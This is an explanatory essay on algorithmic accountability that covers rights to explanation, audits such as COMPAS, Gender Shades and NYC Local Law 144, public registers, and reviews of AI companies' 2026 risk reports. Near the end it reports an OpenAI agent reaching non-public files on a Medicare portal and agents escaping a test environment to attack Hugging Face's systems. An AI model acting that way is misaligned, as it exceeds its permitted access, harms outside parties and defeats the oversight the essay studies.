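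Pamuk wants officials to justify the whole system in public instead of telling each person how to get a better result. They would have to say what the system is meant to achieve, how they weighed one kind of mistake against another, and which groups gain or lose. In 2020, the British government used an algorithm to assign A-level grades, which help determine university places, after it cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages. People could then connect those choices to the students who lost out. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned. Pamuk thinks that telling each student how to get a better grade would have hidden this pattern.

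The grades case supports the argument that people need to see how a system treats different groups. But students could also compare their own grades with what they had expected, so the scandal did not depend only on information about the system. A public justification would still leave people dependent on experts. Pamuk wants officials to justify a tool's effects on different groups, but researchers disagreed about those effects in Allegheny County, so someone would still have to check the officials' figures.

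### Why people should keep the right

The objection to counterfactuals is strongest when an agency uses them as instructions, but Sara would use one as evidence. If the city told her that she would have kept her benefit without the €2,400 deposit, she could show the tribunal her brother's bank transfer instead of changing how she lives. Pamuk accepts that correct counterfactuals increase what people can achieve and that transparency may help them contest decisions, especially compared with total opacity. Withholding reasons from a parent who had lost a child would not make that parent less dependent on the agency.

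Affected people also know things that no review of the whole system would uncover, such as the fact that one deposit was a loan. Sara can correct that mistake only if she learns that the deposit mattered. This seems to be the best reason to keep an individual right to an explanation.

BEUC adds that companies expecting to explain their decisions will be less willing to use criteria they would be ashamed to disclose. That is plausible where people ask for explanations often enough, but many won't know they can. BEUC therefore wants organisations to send explanations without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request. It also wants people to be able to complain about an inadequate explanation to the authorities that enforce the AI Act.

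By using the right, CK won a ruling that applies across the EU, but it came more than five years after an Austrian court first decided in her favour. The dispute then went back to Vienna, where a court had to decide what the company must tell her. Few people would persist that long over a phone contract. Edwards and Veale's objection is therefore a good reason to give people help, such as free advice or a consumer group that can complain for them.

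Such a group could also find patterns of mistakes that no single person would recognise. If an adviser read several letters like Sara's, each showing a loan counted as wages, they would have good reason to ask the city to check the cases of people who never asked for an explanation.

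## Do audits, assessments and disclosure change conduct?

An adviser who suspects a pattern of mistakes in a city's letters can't open the city's files, but an auditor often can. An audit is a structured examination of a system or its records against a stated standard. Governments and companies also use impact assessments, model documentation and public registers to reveal problems. All of these produce documents, but most of the evidence on whether they change what organisations do comes from a handful of cases.

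### How the mechanisms work

In an internal audit, a company's own staff examine a system before launch. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed a procedure with five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors ask what the system is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's ethical principles apply.
2. Mapping: they identify everyone who worked on the system, interview them and start a list of ways it could fail.
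3. Artifact collection: they gather the records of the data, the model and the design, and note what is missing.
4. Testing: they test the system for the failures on their list, giving priority to the most serious.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles and recommend repairs, or recommend that the company abandon the product.

Raji and colleagues examine two invented products. A tool that screens reports of child abuse could break up families through false alarms and leave children in danger when it misses a case. The mapping stage suggests that even a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles would fail some people with autism and people from cultures where smiling is more formal. The training photographs are another concern because 77.8% of them show people aged 45 or under.

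Internal auditors can see training data and earlier versions of a model, which companies usually hide from outsiders as trade secrets. They can also act before anyone is harmed. But they work for the company they audit. Raji and colleagues propose a design for audits but do not test whether it changes what companies launch.

Outside audits take two main forms. Journalists and researchers may test a system without its owner's permission, or an organisation may hire an auditor to check its system against fixed requirements. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes the second form. Under this framework, auditors turn a law into criteria and look for evidence on each. They also check how the organisation manages risk, because a statistical test alone can miss much of the harm.

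An impact assessment is a forecast of whom a system will affect and how badly. Canadian federal departments must complete one before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. Their answers to a questionnaire place the system on one of four levels, and the higher levels require stronger safeguards, such as review by outside experts and having a human make the final decision.

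Model documentation is usually a model card, which describes what the model is for, how well it works for different groups and where it fails. A public register lists the systems, such as Amsterdam's Smart Check, that a government uses.

| Mechanism | Who answers | To whom | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The product team | The company's auditors and managers | Repairs, or no launch |
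| Outside audit | The company or public body | Journalists, researchers, clients or a regulator | Bad publicity, lost sales, a fine or a court order |
| Impact assessment | The organisation planning to use the system | A ministry, regulator or ethics board | Extra safeguards, or a refusal |
| Model documentation | The developer | Customers and other developers | Customers choose another model |
| Public register | The public body using the system | Elected representatives, the press and residents | Questions and political pressure |

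Nobody has a duty to read a model card or a register, so the consequences in the last two rows are the least certain. Developers also choose what to write. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers filled in the section on training most often and neglected those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact, so a customer could easily learn how a model was trained but not when it fails.

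### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the best-known outside audit of an algorithm, examined COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, used public records requests to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. The percentages below are calculated from ProPublica's counts, with medium and high scores combined as "higher risk".

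| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. A Black defendant who did not reoffend was almost twice as likely as a white one to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied with figures like those in the last row, which show that a higher-risk label meant roughly the same thing for both groups.

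Both sides had their numbers right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why they could hardly have come out otherwise. Let $p$ be the share of a group who reoffend, $t$ the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and $v$ the share of flagged people who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags is then

$$f = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t$$

A tool that predicts reoffending can treat two groups equally by two measures and unequally by a third. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 400 of 1,000 in group B. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In group A, it flags 300 people correctly and 200 wrongly, so it wrongly flags 40% of the 500 people who don't reoffend. In group B, it flags 240 people correctly and 160 wrongly, so it wrongly flags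 27% of the 600 who don't reoffend.

Better programming would not remove the conflict, because a tool can't equalise all three measures unless the two groups reoffend at the same rate or it makes no mistakes. With Broward County's reoffending rates, the false-alarm rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the white rate even if $t$ and $v$ had been the same for both groups. It was 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. The reoffending rates themselves may be distorted, since they count new charges, and police who patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily will charge more of the people who live there.

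ProPublica's audit inspired a great deal of research on fairness but had only a small effect on the courts. Two months after it appeared, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could keep using COMPAS at sentencing, with limits. The court required reports containing the scores to carry written warnings, including one that some studies had questioned how the tool classified minority offenders. No court had said which kind of error rate mattered, so Northpointe could answer a finding of bias with a respectable definition of fairness that its product nearly met.

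### Face-analysis companies named in an audit

Companies responded much more strongly to an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++, on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Their 2018 paper, *Gender Shades*, reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

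Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the 2018 audit | Error for darker-skinned women, original test | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
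| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

This is unusually good evidence that an audit changed conduct, because it has a comparison group. However, the comparison companies had not been tested before, so nobody knows whether they had been improving too. The named companies might also have replaced their old models that year anyway. But it would be quite a coincidence if all three publicly embarrassed companies had improved for other reasons while their rivals still made errors at about the rate those three had before.

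The companies may have improved most on the kind of photographs they knew researchers would use. They also had an easy choice, because recognizing darker-skinned women more accurately made the product better for customers. No company could narrow Broward County's false-alarm gap with so little sacrifice. The test also measured only accuracy, so a company could pass it and still sell the software for uses that many people would object to.

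### New York City's law on hiring tools

Buolamwini and her colleagues depended on publicity, whereas New York City made audits a legal requirement. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or recommends candidates for jobs and promotions. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains that an employer may not use such a tool without a bias audit from the past year, a public summary of the results and notices to candidates. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation.

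The auditor must be independent and must report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

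For tools that give candidates a score, the city compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores how scores are spread above and below the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the shares are equal and their ratio is 1.0. But the employer might interview only the top 20 candidates, and if 18 of them are men, the audit would miss that disparity.

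Few employers published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the job pages of 391 employers. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and one that publishes nothing may use no such tool, may have decided that people make its real decisions, or may be ignoring its duty. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They also found that nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which may mean that the tools were fair or that employers with bad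 results didn't publish them. Employers have an incentive not to publish bad results, because a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, while publishing nothing risks a modest penalty, although each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The city's enforcement did little to alter those incentives. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, the department had found one problem and the Comptroller's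 staff found 17 cases of potential non-compliance.

The department's reliance on complaints was part of the problem. A summary of the findings reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog, notes that applicants often don't know a tool has screened them, particularly when an employer has posted no audit. The employers most likely to be breaking the law were therefore the least likely to attract a complaint. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations. The law may work better than it did in its first years if the department starts looking for violations itself.

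### Public registers

A register could help with the problem of unnoticed tools, at least in government, but only if it is complete. In a 2025 statement reposted by Public Personnel Law (2025), the Comptroller reported that New York State had no inventory of its agencies' AI, although they were using it to monitor prisoners' phone calls and catch fraudulent applications for driving licences. New York City publishes an annual list, but it relies on agencies to declare their own tools, according to City & State (2026), which covered another review by the Comptroller in August. A city spokesman replied that the list published in March contained a record number of tools. That is some progress, though the list may have grown either because agencies are using more AI or because they are declaring it more fully.

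British experience suggests that a duty to register algorithmic tools needs enforcement. The government told central departments in 2024 that they had to publish records of their tools. By January 2025 they had published only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee.

All of this evidence measures whether agencies fill in the form, not whether registering a system changes how they use it. A register can still help investigators, such as the journalists who tested Rotterdam's model, find systems to examine.

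### Leading AI companies in 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI systems now publish reports on the systems' risks and invite outsiders to review them. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered risks including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

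Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

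A judgment that a model is safe because it can't do much damage has to be revisited for each more capable model. If a later model could do serious damage, safety would depend on the safeguards, which the reviewers trusted least.

Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers may still soften their criticism when a company holds a veto, and readers cannot tell whether they have.

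Anthropic has since widened METR's access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Level Access* (Akinai, 2026, in Japanese) reports that from October six METR staff could use almost the same internal tools as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. It could still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR was free to tell readers about the removals and give its main conclusions, but outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind them.

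A company also partly controls the standard it is audited against. Anthropic had defined an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed that threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an "updated threshold" for the same risk. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold as it learns more, but an auditor can't hold the company to a threshold it is free to change.

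Reviews have had some effect on what Anthropic writes. When METR (2026) examined the company's February report, it agreed with the conclusion on other grounds but found that the report's evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the public report. Correcting a report is useful, but it is a smaller change than delaying a release or strengthening a safeguard.

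An incident in Australia shows how much disclosure depends on the company that has the records. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching healthcare costs got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files. According to *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026), neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the agent saw patients' records, and investigators were still examining the government's allegation that it also wrote files to a server.

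Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from news reports and OpenAI's own account. OpenAI discovered the June access only in mid-August, while reviewing old records after a more serious incident. It waited until 10 September to tell the Australian government, in an email to a public inbox. Officials read the email the next day but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

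OpenAI itself noticed nothing for about eight of the twelve weeks, so a rule requiring prompt notice would have shortened only the last four. To detect the behaviour sooner, OpenAI would have needed to monitor for it as it happened. The agency that received the news was also slow to use it, showing that disclosure needs a recipient competent to act on it.

In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026), the suit alleges that the attack was foreseeable given how OpenAI had chosen to test its models, and Bonta described it as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer.

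Bonta also told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." Nissenbaum would give the same answer to anyone who blames the computer. No court has ruled yet, so the case is evidence about who can be called to account, but not about whether OpenAI is liable. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of deceptive claims about safety. If that part succeeds, states will be able to enforce AI companies' voluntary statements as promises. Companies might then be more careful to do what they say, or they might equally say less.

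### When audits change conduct

Some critics think weak audits are worse than none because they make a company look supervised. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and its authority over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges thinks presenting METR as a real check looks like an attempt to escape oversight.

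The reviews published since then answer part of this criticism. An organisation that existed to flatter Anthropic would be unlikely to call its evidence inadequate and announce that it had removed the most informative parts. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because METR can embarrass the company but can't stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

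Local Law 144 is a better example for the critics. An employer can truthfully report an impact ratio above 0.8 and tell applicants that an independent auditor has examined its software, even though the method used to calculate the ratio may miss the bias that matters.

By contrast, the face-analysis companies made large improvements, and Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after its own tests. The successes and failures differ more in what the auditors could see, whether anyone could dispute the measure, and how likely a bad result was to have consequences than in whether the law required the audit.

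Access is the first condition, because the others are useless without it. Anyone could buy the face-analysis services and test them, and Florida's public records law let journalists obtain the COMPAS scores. But New York City's inspectors often could not tell which employers used a tool, and in the Medicare breach, OpenAI had to search its own records before the government knew there was anything to ask about.

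With a fixed standard, a company cannot defend a bad result by switching to another measure. Northpointe could cite another respectable measure in its defence, but no company could do so after misjudging a third of darker-skinned women. Standards for catastrophic risk are much less developed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns against talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies when they do not make standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and when researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would undermine human control. Anthropic's report helps by dividing its case into eight numbered claims, but several of them describe something as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and reviewers can disagree about what would prove such a claim wrong.

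Auditors often have to give up some independence to get more access. Buolamwini and Gebru needed nothing from the companies and could publish what they liked, but they saw only outputs. METR sees far more, but Anthropic sets the terms. A regulator with a legal right to inspect files, and enough staff to do so, would not have to give up independence for access.

Whether a sanction changes conduct seems to depend more on how likely it is than on whether it is a legal penalty. The face-analysis companies faced no fine, but they knew that researchers could repeat the test and that customers would read the results. Employers in New York faced legal penalties, but hardly anyone was trying to impose them. Publicity is probably enough when the repair is cheap and improves the product. When a change would be expensive, such as slowing the release of a new model, a company has much more reason to put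 up with bad publicity, and someone needs the power to compel the change.

Meeting these conditions need not be expensive for an ordinary welfare office. Sara's city could give an outside auditor the legal right to pick 200 stopped benefits at random and compare each income estimate with the claimant's bank records. If only 1% of the decisions were wrong, the sample would have an 87% chance of containing at least one mistake, and at 5% it would almost certainly contain several. Before the audit, the council would have to define income, so that the city could not later argue that a loan counts, and decide how many mistakes would be enough to suspend the model.
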